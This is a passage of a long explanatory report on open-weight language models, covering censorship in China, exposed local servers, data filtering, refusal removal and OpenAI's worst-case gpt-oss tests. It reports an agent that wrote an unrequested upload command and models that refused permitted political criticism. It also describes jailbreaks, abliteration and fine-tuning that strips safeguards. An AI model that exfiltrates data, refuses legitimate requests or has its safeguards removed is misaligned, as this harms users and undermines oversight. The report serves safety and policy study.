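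A model also needs working memory for the conversation. In August 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated the largest model that would fit on a gaming graphics card. Epoch allowed 0.54 bytes per parameter, about 7 GB of working memory for a conversation of 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words), and about 2 GB for other software. That leaves room for 27 billion parameters on a card with 24 GB of memory, and for about 40 billion on Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 GB. Some models write 20,000 tokens, including their reasoning and the answer, which would require about 16 GB of working memory. The RTX 5090 would then hold only about 25 billion parameters, unless the user compressed the working memory as well.

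### What the hardware costs

Graphics cards have become much more expensive since Epoch made its estimate, when an RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500. Digital Citizen's *GPU Prices Remain Under Pressure* put the lowest US price for that card in 2026 at $3,899, compared with $1,999 at launch. The Next Web found one version listed at $4,982, after two rounds of price rises that manufacturers blamed on a shortage of memory chips. These prices don't include the rest of the computer.

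Laptops are an alternative. *Data Center Intelligence at the Price of a Laptop*, by the investor Tunguz (March 2026), prices a laptop for running a nine-billion-parameter Qwen model at $5,000. But the model needs only 12 GB of memory, so a much cheaper machine should be able to run it.

Many people have to choose between buying a better computer and accepting a weaker model on the one they have. The makers of Survival LLM tested the app's two smaller models on 22 questions about blackouts and first aid. The 27-billion-parameter model got the main point right in 21 cases and the eight-billion-parameter model in 14. Setting up the app takes between 20 minutes and two and a half hours, although the user spends only about five minutes of that clicking. Many of the Beijing students never activated their free VPN, which took less than five minutes to set up.

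### How far home-sized models trail the best

Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on one gaming graphics card performed as well as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It fitted trend lines to the scores of both groups and measured the average lag between them. The lag was 6.3 months on a combined index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, about seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Epoch warned that developers tune small models to particular tests more often than large ones, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer.

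Epoch's later estimates cover open-weight models of any size, most of which would not fit on a home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, gives an average lag of four months since January 2026, and six to seven months for cyber capabilities. Another analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. This difference would arise if developers tuned their models to the public tests.

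Epoch AI's scores allow a rough update for home-sized models. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* gives the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026 a score of 144 points on its general index. Epoch AI reports that the best models had reached about 144 points by the end of March 2025, which implies a lag of 11 months. This estimate is based on a single model, and the downloadable version may perform slightly differently.

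Other tests show small models improving quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported in April that Qwen3.5 27B had matched OpenAI's GPT-5, released the previous August, at its medium setting. In August, Willison (2026) noted that the successor to Qwen3.5 27B, Qwen3.8 27B, scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' index, one point behind DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has more than 60 times as many parameters. But Z.AI's GLM-5.3, a much more capable open-weight model released that month, scored 60, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*.

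Artificial Analysis has since made its index harder, so newer scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* now gives the model 20 points, against a median of 11 for models of similar size. That score depends on long reasoning, which took almost half an hour per task even on a hosted service. With reasoning switched off, the model scores 10. Artificial Analysis notes that Alibaba has already released a newer model small enough to run at home.

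A home user is therefore probably up to a year behind, and perhaps further behind on difficult work. This lag matters a lot for programming, but much less for asking about an event in 1989.

### Getting the file into China

The largest collection of open-weight models is on Hugging Face, an American site. People in mainland China have been unable to open it without a VPN since at least 12 September 2023, according to L-Squared's *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*. The company confirmed the problem to Matsakis a month later and blamed government regulations (*Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China*, 2023). Users in an undated forum thread, *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, report that a related site for trying out models has also become unreachable.

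It is not clear why China blocked the site. L-Squared mainly suggests that the site offered models that did not comply with the Interim Measures, which had taken effect four weeks earlier. The government may also have wanted developers to use Chinese platforms. Researchers at companies and universities often have legal access to a VPN, so L-Squared expected the block to mainly affect hobbyists and beginners. Some of them had reason to be wary of using a VPN, since the authorities had recently confiscated three years' salary from a programmer who had used one.

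Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, reports that Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, even though the block stops people in China from opening the site directly.

They do have other sources. Alibaba's ModelScope had over 1,000 models and 45 million downloads in July 2023, though Hugging Face had more than 365,000 models a few months later. Xinference, a program that runs models, automatically downloads from ModelScope on a computer set to Simplified Chinese, according to its *Download Sources* documentation. For anyone who has trouble reaching Hugging Face, the documentation suggests a mirror, a copy of the site at another address.

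Ordinary open-weight models are therefore fairly easy to get in China. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) notes that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, so altered copies may be harder to find. This matters for a model such as R1, whose unaltered version repeats the government's position.

Hugging Face can also remove files itself. Weeks after Hugging Face confirmed the block, 404 Media found that the company had taken down models that imitated Xi Jinping's singing voice but still hosted similar ones of Joe Biden. Some distributors avoid relying on a central host. For example, Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* lists open models that users download from one another.

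### One successful download

Because a model needs only one successful download, people can get it through blocking that makes a VPN almost useless. Suppose that blocking is so effective that a VPN works on just one evening in ten. A person who relies on it to read foreign news is cut off on the other nine. A person who wants a single file and tries every evening for a month has this chance of at least one working connection:

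1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

The calculation assumes that each evening's chance is independent of the others, which would be false if the state cut off all foreign traffic for a month. The connection also has to last long enough to download the file, which takes two hours for 18 GB at 20 megabits per second, although many programs can resume an interrupted download.

Copies can then spread inside the country without the internet, since an 18 GB file fits on an ordinary memory stick. A censor who wants to stop this has to search devices or frighten people, which is much more intrusive than filtering traffic. But getting a model with more recent information requires another download.

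### Use without a connection

A local model keeps working during an internet shutdown, when even a good VPN is useless. Survival LLM is an example of what an ordinary user could install beforehand. It combines a model with a 9 GB library that includes about 930,000 Wikipedia articles, and each answer lists the articles it draws on. On a MacBook Pro, a full battery lasts for roughly 100 to 300 questions.

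The app's makers intended it for emergencies such as blackouts, but in a country that blocks Wikipedia, downloading it would also give people a large part of the encyclopedia. The app's existence does not show that people use such apps during shutdowns, and it would help only those who had installed it in advance.

Local use is also private only as long as the model has no tools that connect to the internet. As Bartlett explains, the weights are numbers and cannot open a connection themselves. But many people now run models inside agent software, which carries out the commands a model writes. In October 2026 the AI company Cohere published a case in which Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, running in a test environment, wrote a command, without being asked, to upload a test string to Alibaba's cloud storage in Beijing. The environment blocked the connection.

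Cohere saw this in fewer than one call in 100,000 and could not tell whether it was deliberate or left over from training. Even a rare unexplained connection could be serious for a dissident. Using the model only for chat, or blocking its tools' network access, removes this risk.

### A census of altered models

Sokhansanj made the first large count of altered models in September 2025 by searching Hugging Face for words their publishers tend to use. These included "uncensored", "unfiltered", "jailbreak" and "abliterated", which describes models whose weights have been edited to suppress refusals. After removing duplicates and other kinds of software, such as image generators, Sokhansanj counted 8,608 repositories (published collections of files) from 1,303 accounts. They made up less than half a percent of the more than two million models on the site.

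The search probably included some models that nobody had altered to remove refusals, because its terms included "roleplay" and "unlock" and Sokhansanj kept ambiguous cases. It would also have missed altered models not labelled as such. Many of the 8,608 repositories duplicate a model from another repository in a different format. A single account, which appears to mostly convert other people's models, hosted 1,593 of the repositories.

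Altered models appeared at an increasing rate, especially in late 2024, with jumps after major releases such as Llama 2. By the summer of 2025 growth had slowed, perhaps because developers were releasing fewer notable models to alter. Versions of Meta's Llama were the most common overall, but Qwen-based models rose from 16.6% of repositories before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards.

Most of the models were small enough to run at home. A model of the most common size, 8.1 billion parameters, takes up about 16 GB at 16 bits per parameter and fits on a good gaming graphics card without compression. Of the repositories, 53.5% contained files in GGUF, a format designed for ordinary computers.

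Compressed versions made up 47.5% of repositories but only 10.1% of recorded downloads. Many of the other downloads may have gone to developers who wanted the full version to alter or compress themselves, or to people renting a server. These figures are rough because Sokhansanj identified compressed versions by their names and labels, without checking the files.

### Why downloads are not users

The repositories had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, only slightly more than the 38.4 million for one popular unaltered model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hugging Face counts downloads for each repository but does not publish how many different users made them. Someone who runs a model on rented servers may download it again each time a new server starts, so one user's automated system can account for hundreds of downloads.

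Other errors make the total too low. The site gave no figure for 837 of the repositories. The count also leaves out copies that people pass to one another, and a company can download a model once and then serve it to thousands of customers. Such hosting probably adds little error for altered models, because only one of the 529 models on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models, was uncensored when Sokhansanj checked.

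Even an accurate count of users would not show why they use these models. Many of the search terms refer to safety refusals in general, and the census did not separate people who wanted political answers from those who wanted sexual role-play or less lecturing. It also did not record which countries the downloads came from.

### Local servers visible from the internet

SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes how the security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned the internet over 293 days for Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it is on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. The scan found 175,108 machines running Ollama that were open to the internet, in 130 countries.

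The Hacker News (2026) reports that China had a little over 30% of them, more than any other country. That is about 53,000 machines. The United States, Germany, France, South Korea, India and Russia were also in the top ten. Blocking Hugging Face has evidently not stopped people in China from running open-weight models.

The number of people who run a model at home is much harder to estimate. The scan could not detect anyone who left Ollama on its default setting or used a different program, so it must have missed most private users. It also counted many machines that were not in homes. SentinelLABS attributes about a third to large cloud companies and another third to telecom and residential networks. The scan detected 36% of the machines only once, and some of those may have been home computers counted more than once because their internet addresses changed. About 23,000 machines accounted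 for most of the activity.

The models on these machines were mostly small and compressed. Four-bit versions made up 72% of the compression formats SentinelLABS observed, and the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, on 26% of machines. At least 201 machines had standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety limits. The scan may have missed others, because it could read only some of the instructions and would not have recognised a model whose weights someone had altered.

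If one local installation in 100 were open to the internet, China's 53,000 exposed machines would imply 5.3 million installations in total. Even with one user for each, that would be less than 1% of the number of people who used domestic chatbots in 2024, which was over 600 million. If 5% of those running a model regularly looked for censored political information, that would be 265,000 people. In the Beijing experiment, 5% is about the highest share consistent with the results for students who were given access and nothing else. The 1-in-100 and 5% figures are assumptions, and the true number of people could easily be ten times higher or lower. People who go to the trouble of running a model privately may also be more interested in censored subjects than the students were.

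Neither Sokhansanj nor SentinelLABS measured whether people in a censored country use local models to ask about politics. Finding out would take a survey like those Russian pollsters conduct on VPNs, and people in China might still be reluctant to answer honestly.

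## Knowledge a model hides and knowledge it lacks

A person who asks a local model about a censored event and gets an official statement cannot tell why the model gave that answer. The developer may have trained the model to withhold facts that it learned from the web. State media may have slanted the model's training text, or that text may have left the facts out. The cause matters once the weights are public, because a user can recover withheld facts far more easily than facts the model never learned.

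### Facts that Qwen models withhold

Alibaba's Qwen3 models often give a false answer about a censored subject but sometimes give a correct one when asked again, so at least some of the facts must be in the weights. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used two of these models to test ways of getting true answers and detecting false ones.

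The researchers had an OpenAI model write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, such as the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They put every question to Qwen3-32B five times and kept the 100 that it answered least accurately. They used 10 of these to tune the methods and 90 to test them. To get a list of correct facts, they asked GPT-4.1-mini, which does not have this censorship, each question 20 times. They kept a fact if it appeared in at least three of the 20 answers and a Google model confirmed it. This gave them more than 1,500 facts to check the Qwen models' answers against.

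Some methods changed only the input. The researchers told the model to be honest, first showed it truthful answers to unrelated questions, or gave it a text to continue instead of a question in a chat. Other methods changed the model, for example by fine-tuning it on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China, or by suppressing the internal activity associated with refusals.

The most reliable methods were showing the model unrelated answers, having it continue a text and fine-tuning it on honesty. The largest gain came from fine-tuning the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Over ten answers to each question, the original model gave 26% of the reference facts and the fine-tuned one gave 73%. The fine-tuning examples did not cover the censored subjects, so the model cannot have learned these facts from them.

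The examples may not have worked by making the model honest. Filling the conversation with ordinary exchanges also helped, as did fine-tuning on a standard set of chat examples. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of the methods simply impair a model's ability to hide information.

Two of the methods that change only the input also worked on three much larger models, DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. All three began with honesty scores below 30 out of 100 and improved considerably. But no method eliminated every false answer.

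The 90 questions are not a fair sample of Chinese politics. The researchers favored questions that drew a mixture of true and false answers over ones that the model always refused, which made it more likely that there would be facts to recover. The reference list also includes only what GPT-4.1-mini happened to mention.

### Why censorship is useful for research on lying

Researchers testing a lie detector for language models need cases where a model gives a false answer although it has learned the true one. They have usually created these cases by training a model to keep a secret or pursue a hidden goal. But this training can leave obvious traces, so a detector may work on these models for reasons that would not apply to an ordinary model.

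State censorship gives researchers test cases they did not have to construct. Companies trained the models for commercial use, and the true answers are on the public record. Because the weights are also public, anyone can examine a model's internal activity while it writes a falsehood.

One of the simplest and most effective methods that Casademunt and colleagues tried was to show a censored model its own answer as if another model had written it, then ask whether it was accurate. The censored models judged accuracy almost as well as GPT-4.1-mini. Asking a model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate was less reliable. This worked for Qwen3-32B, but the smaller model reported errors more often after true answers than after false ones.

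The researchers also trained probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. They used identical statements that followed an instruction to be either accurate or inaccurate. None of the training data concerned Chinese politics, yet on the smaller model the probes did nearly as well as asking the model to judge its own answers, and they took less compute. On Qwen3-32B they did worse. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a later study of probes, also used Chinese political censorship as a test. It left out refusals, so the probes had to separate true answers from deceptive ones.

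Censored models may be easier to catch than a model that deceives people to pursue its own goal. Censored models give false answers on a limited set of subjects, and their developers had little reason to train them to fool a lie detector.

### State media in the training data

Making a model answer honestly can reveal only what it learned. If state media shaped its training text, an honest answer may still favour the state. Waight and colleagues looked for such text in CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training language models. They compared its Chinese pages with about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought.

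About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64% of the Chinese part, shared long passages with these articles, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of this material.

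OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether five of the companies' models had memorised state media. They took 20-word phrases typical of state media and gave each model the first ten words. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases correctly, at least as often as they completed phrases typical of the Chinese web in general. A model is very unlikely to produce the exact words by chance, so the phrases it completed were probably in its training data.

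Memorised phrases do not show that state media changes a model's answers. To test whether it does, the researchers took copies of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta with little Chinese in its training data, and trained them further on Chinese text. They trained one copy on scripted articles, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media on the same topics and dates, and a third on other Chinese web pages.

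After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to China's government than the original model's answers nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other texts also moved the answers in this direction, but less. The researchers also asked the original model and the copies trained on 64,000 articles, in Chinese, whether China is an autocracy. The original and the copy trained on web pages said that it is. The copy trained on unscripted news called China's political system a hybrid, and the copy trained on scripted articles called China a democratic country.

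The difference between scripted and unscripted news is the most informative result, because both covered the same events. But the figure of 6,400 articles is a poor guide to how much propaganda it would take to influence a commercial model. The articles were grouped at the end of Llama's training, while a developer would normally mix them with a vast amount of other text.

Waight and colleagues also asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, all translated into one language, without knowing which language each question had been asked in. They found the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to China's government in 75.3% of pairs, compared with about half for questions that did not concern China. When a language model judged the answers, the figure was 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude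 Opus, higher than for the smaller models from the same companies. The difference also appeared with questions that real users had asked.

To see whether this happens outside China, the researchers chose 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. They asked four models about each country in that language and in English. The less press freedom a country had, the more the answers in its own language tended to favour its government. Using Chinese or Spanish for the comparison instead of English made little difference. Waight and colleagues have since repeated the audit with newer models.

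The 37-country result is a correlation, and countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, including how much people publish online in their languages. The Llama experiment makes the researchers' explanation more plausible by showing that state media can have this effect.

American models can also adopt foreign speech rules in a more obvious way. Osmonbekov describes tests by the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. Ten commercial models refused 34% of requests to criticise the authorities in five countries with restrictive speech laws, compared with 14% for five freer countries. Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, wrote all five protest flyers requested against Donald Trump and none of the five against Xi Jinping. One refusal included a statement that such criticism could be illegal in China, although the testers were in Australia.

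### The same question in two scripts

Comparing Chinese answers with English ones is imperfect because a translated question may not mean quite the same thing. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025) avoided this problem in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* by writing each question with the same wording in both Simplified and Traditional Chinese characters. Simplified characters are standard in mainland China, while Taiwan and Hong Kong, where people have been freer to publish, mainly use Traditional ones.

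The study, by the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab and others, covered seven Western models. The researchers asked about 582 keywords censored in China, 500 political prisoners and 65 other sensitive subjects, and used 491 neutral nouns as a control. When they asked ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese characters about the Uyghurs, one answer mentioned only "some tense relations" with Han people. When they asked in Traditional characters, the answer described camps and forced indoctrination.

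The researchers compared refusals, tone, word associations and how closely answers resembled censored text. To measure that resemblance, they trained a classifier on Chinese Wikipedia and on Baidu Baike, a mainland encyclopedia that has to follow censorship rules. The classifier then distinguished state media from the *New York Times*' Chinese edition with 91% accuracy.

Every model showed what the researchers count as censorship bias on at least one measure, but the measures often gave conflicting results. Most models gave more neutral answers in Simplified characters, which is consistent with censorship having removed opinions from the text they learned from. But five of the seven models refused more often in Traditional characters, and the researchers count a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of bias. The classifier rated four models' answers as more like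 censored text in Simplified characters, but rated answers from Anthropic's two models as more like censored text in Traditional characters.

The evidence is particularly weak for Llama 3.2, the only open-weight model in the study. When Ahmed and colleagues asked it questions in Chinese, only the classifier detected a difference, and it also detected one for the neutral nouns. They acknowledge that cultural differences, or the amount of text available in each script, could explain some of their results. Their study supports the general finding that a model's answers depend on the script, but the Llama 2 experiment is much better evidence that state media is a cause.

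### Training a model without hazardous biology

Safety researchers have tried leaving gaps in training data on purpose. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, leaving out biology text that might help someone make a weapon. They tested the models with questions on related but fairly harmless knowledge, so that nobody had to handle dangerous material.

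The filter worked in two steps:

1. Software searched each document for terms from a list. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the main training data, stayed in.
2. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the rest and removed those it judged hazardous.

The strictest version skipped the second step and removed every document the word search flagged. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, and the filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors.

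Multiple-choice tests can make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. On the original biology test, always choosing the longest answer would score 46%. So the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. In that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models still did as well as an unfiltered model on general knowledge and reasoning.

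The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, whereas training the Qwen models on unrelated chats was enough to bring out some of the censored facts.

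Filtering did not stop the models from using information that a user supplied. When the researchers put a biology paper's abstract before each question, the filtered models answered well. Another safeguard, which disrupts a model's processing of hazardous subjects, reduced this ability, but it failed when the researchers also fine-tuned the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without a model, so the model may add little.

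The researchers also trained models on false biology, expecting this to make the real facts harder to learn. It did little to hinder learning and often raised the models' test scores, perhaps because even false texts familiarised the models with the subject.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. Other researchers have removed toxic or other harmful text from training data, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because precise scientific facts come from a few documents, while a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness from almost anywhere. A review of the field, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), finds that filtering out a whole scientific field gives more durable protection than filtering out a niche topic. It remains unclear whether filtering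 can remove skills that are closely tied to useful ones, as attacking computer systems is to defending them.

### How hard it is to put the knowledge back

Later studies have improved filtering but also raised doubts about how long its effects last. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth.

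The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models of most concern are much larger. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions more readily than an unfiltered one, so a model can learn to decline questions about a subject without knowing it well.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second step to filtering. At regular intervals during training, they used some of the removed medical documents to make the model worse at predicting such text. They then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers each model needed to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

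| Parameters | Filtering documents | Filtering tokens | Filtering documents, then unlearning | Filtering documents, with suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, suppression made the knowledge about 20 times harder to restore than filtering alone. Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training, added little. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, also found that every method they tried for removing a skill or a set of facts after training either damaged related abilities or left the knowledge recoverable.

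The amounts in the table are small, though. Filtering alone withstood only about 100,000 tokens of further training, roughly the length of a novel, while the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood hundreds of millions. Much of this gap may come from how the studies measured recovery. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, but it needs the facts to answer questions. The studies also used different subjects and models of different sizes.

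Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the *Deep Ignorance* result more directly in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that the model's resistance to tampering comes largely from how the weights happen to represent the model, rather than from the missing information. Their fine-tuning runs lasted fewer than 300 steps, so the tests do not show what would happen over 10,000.

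Even if the original result holds, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that the computing for one attempt to undo the filter on a *Deep Ignorance* model would cost less than $100. They assume that the attacker already has suitable text, but getting it may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues took their biology texts and questions from a wider collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, and they infer that gathering good text for such an attack could cost tens of thousands of dollars.

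Maiwald and colleagues studied models that work with proteins, where the relevant data is mostly public. They left viral proteins out of the training data, which made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but barely affected their performance on other tasks. The effect grew with the size of the model, as did the cost of reversing it. Even for their largest model, with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuning on the missing data restored the lost performance for about $80. They conclude that filtering may have to be combined with controls on access to the models or the data.

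Other researchers want to avoid training a separate model for each set of permitted subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method that steers unwanted knowledge into one group of weights, which the developer can delete. It removed knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia with less damage to other knowledge than filtering, and it worked better when documents were mislabeled. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) describes a method that produces versions with and without a given ability from a single training run. A company could then publish the restricted version and offer the full one only to vetted customers.

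### What lasts after release, and for whom

Training a model to withhold facts is easier to undo than any other constraint that comes with its weights. A user can undo it without knowing anything about the censored subject, and some methods require no technical skill beyond typing.

Slant from state media is harder to notice, since the model neither refuses to answer nor contradicts what it has learned. Further training could probably correct it without much difficulty, given how quickly such training shifted Llama's answers towards Beijing's positions, but only someone who suspected a slant would try.

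Limits on a model last longest when the knowledge is missing, because nobody can recover it from the weights alone. Filtering training data appeals to safety researchers for this reason, and it would work for a censor for the same reason. The same method can remove material about a pathogen or a massacre, since a filter needs only a list of subjects and a way to recognise them. China's national standard already calls for companies to screen their data sources for illegal content.

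Filtering would in some ways be more useful to a censor than to a safety researcher. The censor mainly wants to keep ordinary readers from learning something, and very few of them would spend even an evening and $100 fine-tuning a model. A group that wants to build a weapon might well do so. Unlike a reader who has never heard of a censored event, such a group also knows what information it is looking for and can give the model a document that contains it.

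But political facts are much harder to filter than a branch of biology. Biographies, travel guides and histories of other countries mention the events of 1989, and a single event is closer to a niche topic than to a whole field. A model trained without any modern Chinese history could not answer the political and historical questions that the same standard requires it to answer.

Filtering training data also affects only the models whose developers do it. People in China can look for a foreign model trained on accounts of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown from the open web, and a group planning an attack can choose a model whose developer didn't filter out hazardous biology.

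## Safety refusals in downloadable models

A group that picks a model trained on unfiltered data may still find that it refuses to help with an attack. On a hosted service, monitoring, filters and user bans back up these refusals, but a downloaded model has only its refusal training. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), calls this training "often easily reversible" for anyone who has the weights.

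Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) measured how much of a model's safety comes from guardrails outside it. When testers kept adjusting their prompts to get past the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the subject. Guardrails improved its resistance to these attacks by 18 to 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. With the guardrails on, the model did at least as well as comparable open-weight models.

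Developers' inability to recall weights also matters when a model turns out to be faulty. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released four months later, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

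### The price of removing refusals

*Open Technical Problems* reports that hostile fine-tuning undoes ordinary safety training within dozens of steps, each a small adjustment to the model's weights. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Most people can instead download one of the altered copies already on Hugging Face.

Removing a model's refusals need not make it less capable. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained a version of gpt-oss that refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept the original's scores on general tests, such as a set of graduate-level science questions.

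How much an attacker gains depends on how often the model refused in the first place. In September 2025, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, reported tests of R1-0528, then DeepSeek's most secure model. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get past refusals, compared with 8% for the US models tested. Newer models also offer little resistance to hacking requests. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, but usually complied when the testers tried again.

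### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before gpt-oss, developers of open-weight models mostly reported how often a new model refused unsafe prompts. Refusal rates are a poor guide to what an attacker could do after retraining the model, so Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested how dangerous they could make gpt-oss before the company released it.

OpenAI researchers assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialised data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Using the company's own training methods, they made one version of the model that no longer refused requests and others that were also trained to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. OpenAI did not release any of these versions.

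The researchers compared these versions with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, they used a copy of o3 without refusals to approximate what a skilled user could get from o3. The table shows the biology version's results.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
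| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Solving problems with protocols that are not online | Worse | Clearly better |

On four further tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, the altered versions averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

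The released model scored zero on the questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, while the altered model outscored human experts. Most of the improvement came from removing refusals and from web browsing. But the altered model did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, a task closer to the help that someone in a laboratory would need.

The extra training made almost no difference to the model's hacking ability. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so the training had no refusals to remove. After training on 264 practice challenges, the model's score on professional-level ones rose by less than the margin of error. It also failed every simulated network attack unless the researchers gave it hints. Most of its failures came from wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools and giving up on promising approaches, and had little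 to do with security knowledge.

An attacker could partly make up for this by trying repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that solving 75% of the professional challenges would take 367 attempts at each. That might be practical for someone searching a private copy of a program for flaws, but so many attempts on a live system would probably attract attention.

### Why OpenAI released it

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), one of two questions behind the release was whether an attacker could bring the model up to the level the company calls "High". In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help that they could not get otherwise to create a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in biology or hacking.

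Wallace and colleagues also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would make open-weight models as a whole much more capable in biology. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. They concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of risk.

The comparison was cautious in one respect, because Wallace and colleagues had not fine-tuned the other open-weight models. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it probably was, but it also meant that nobody had measured how dangerous an attacker could make those models. The researchers may have underestimated the danger of gpt-oss too, since they used fairly small training sets and simple tools.

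Wallace and colleagues themselves point out a further weakness in comparing each model only with its rivals. If developers accept any release that scores no more than five points above the best open-weight model, ten releases in a row could raise the best score by 50 points, although each passed the test. Wallace and colleagues therefore say that developers should also consider how dangerous a model is in absolute terms.

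### Kimi K3 in a simulated network

A year later, open-weight models were much better at hacking. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

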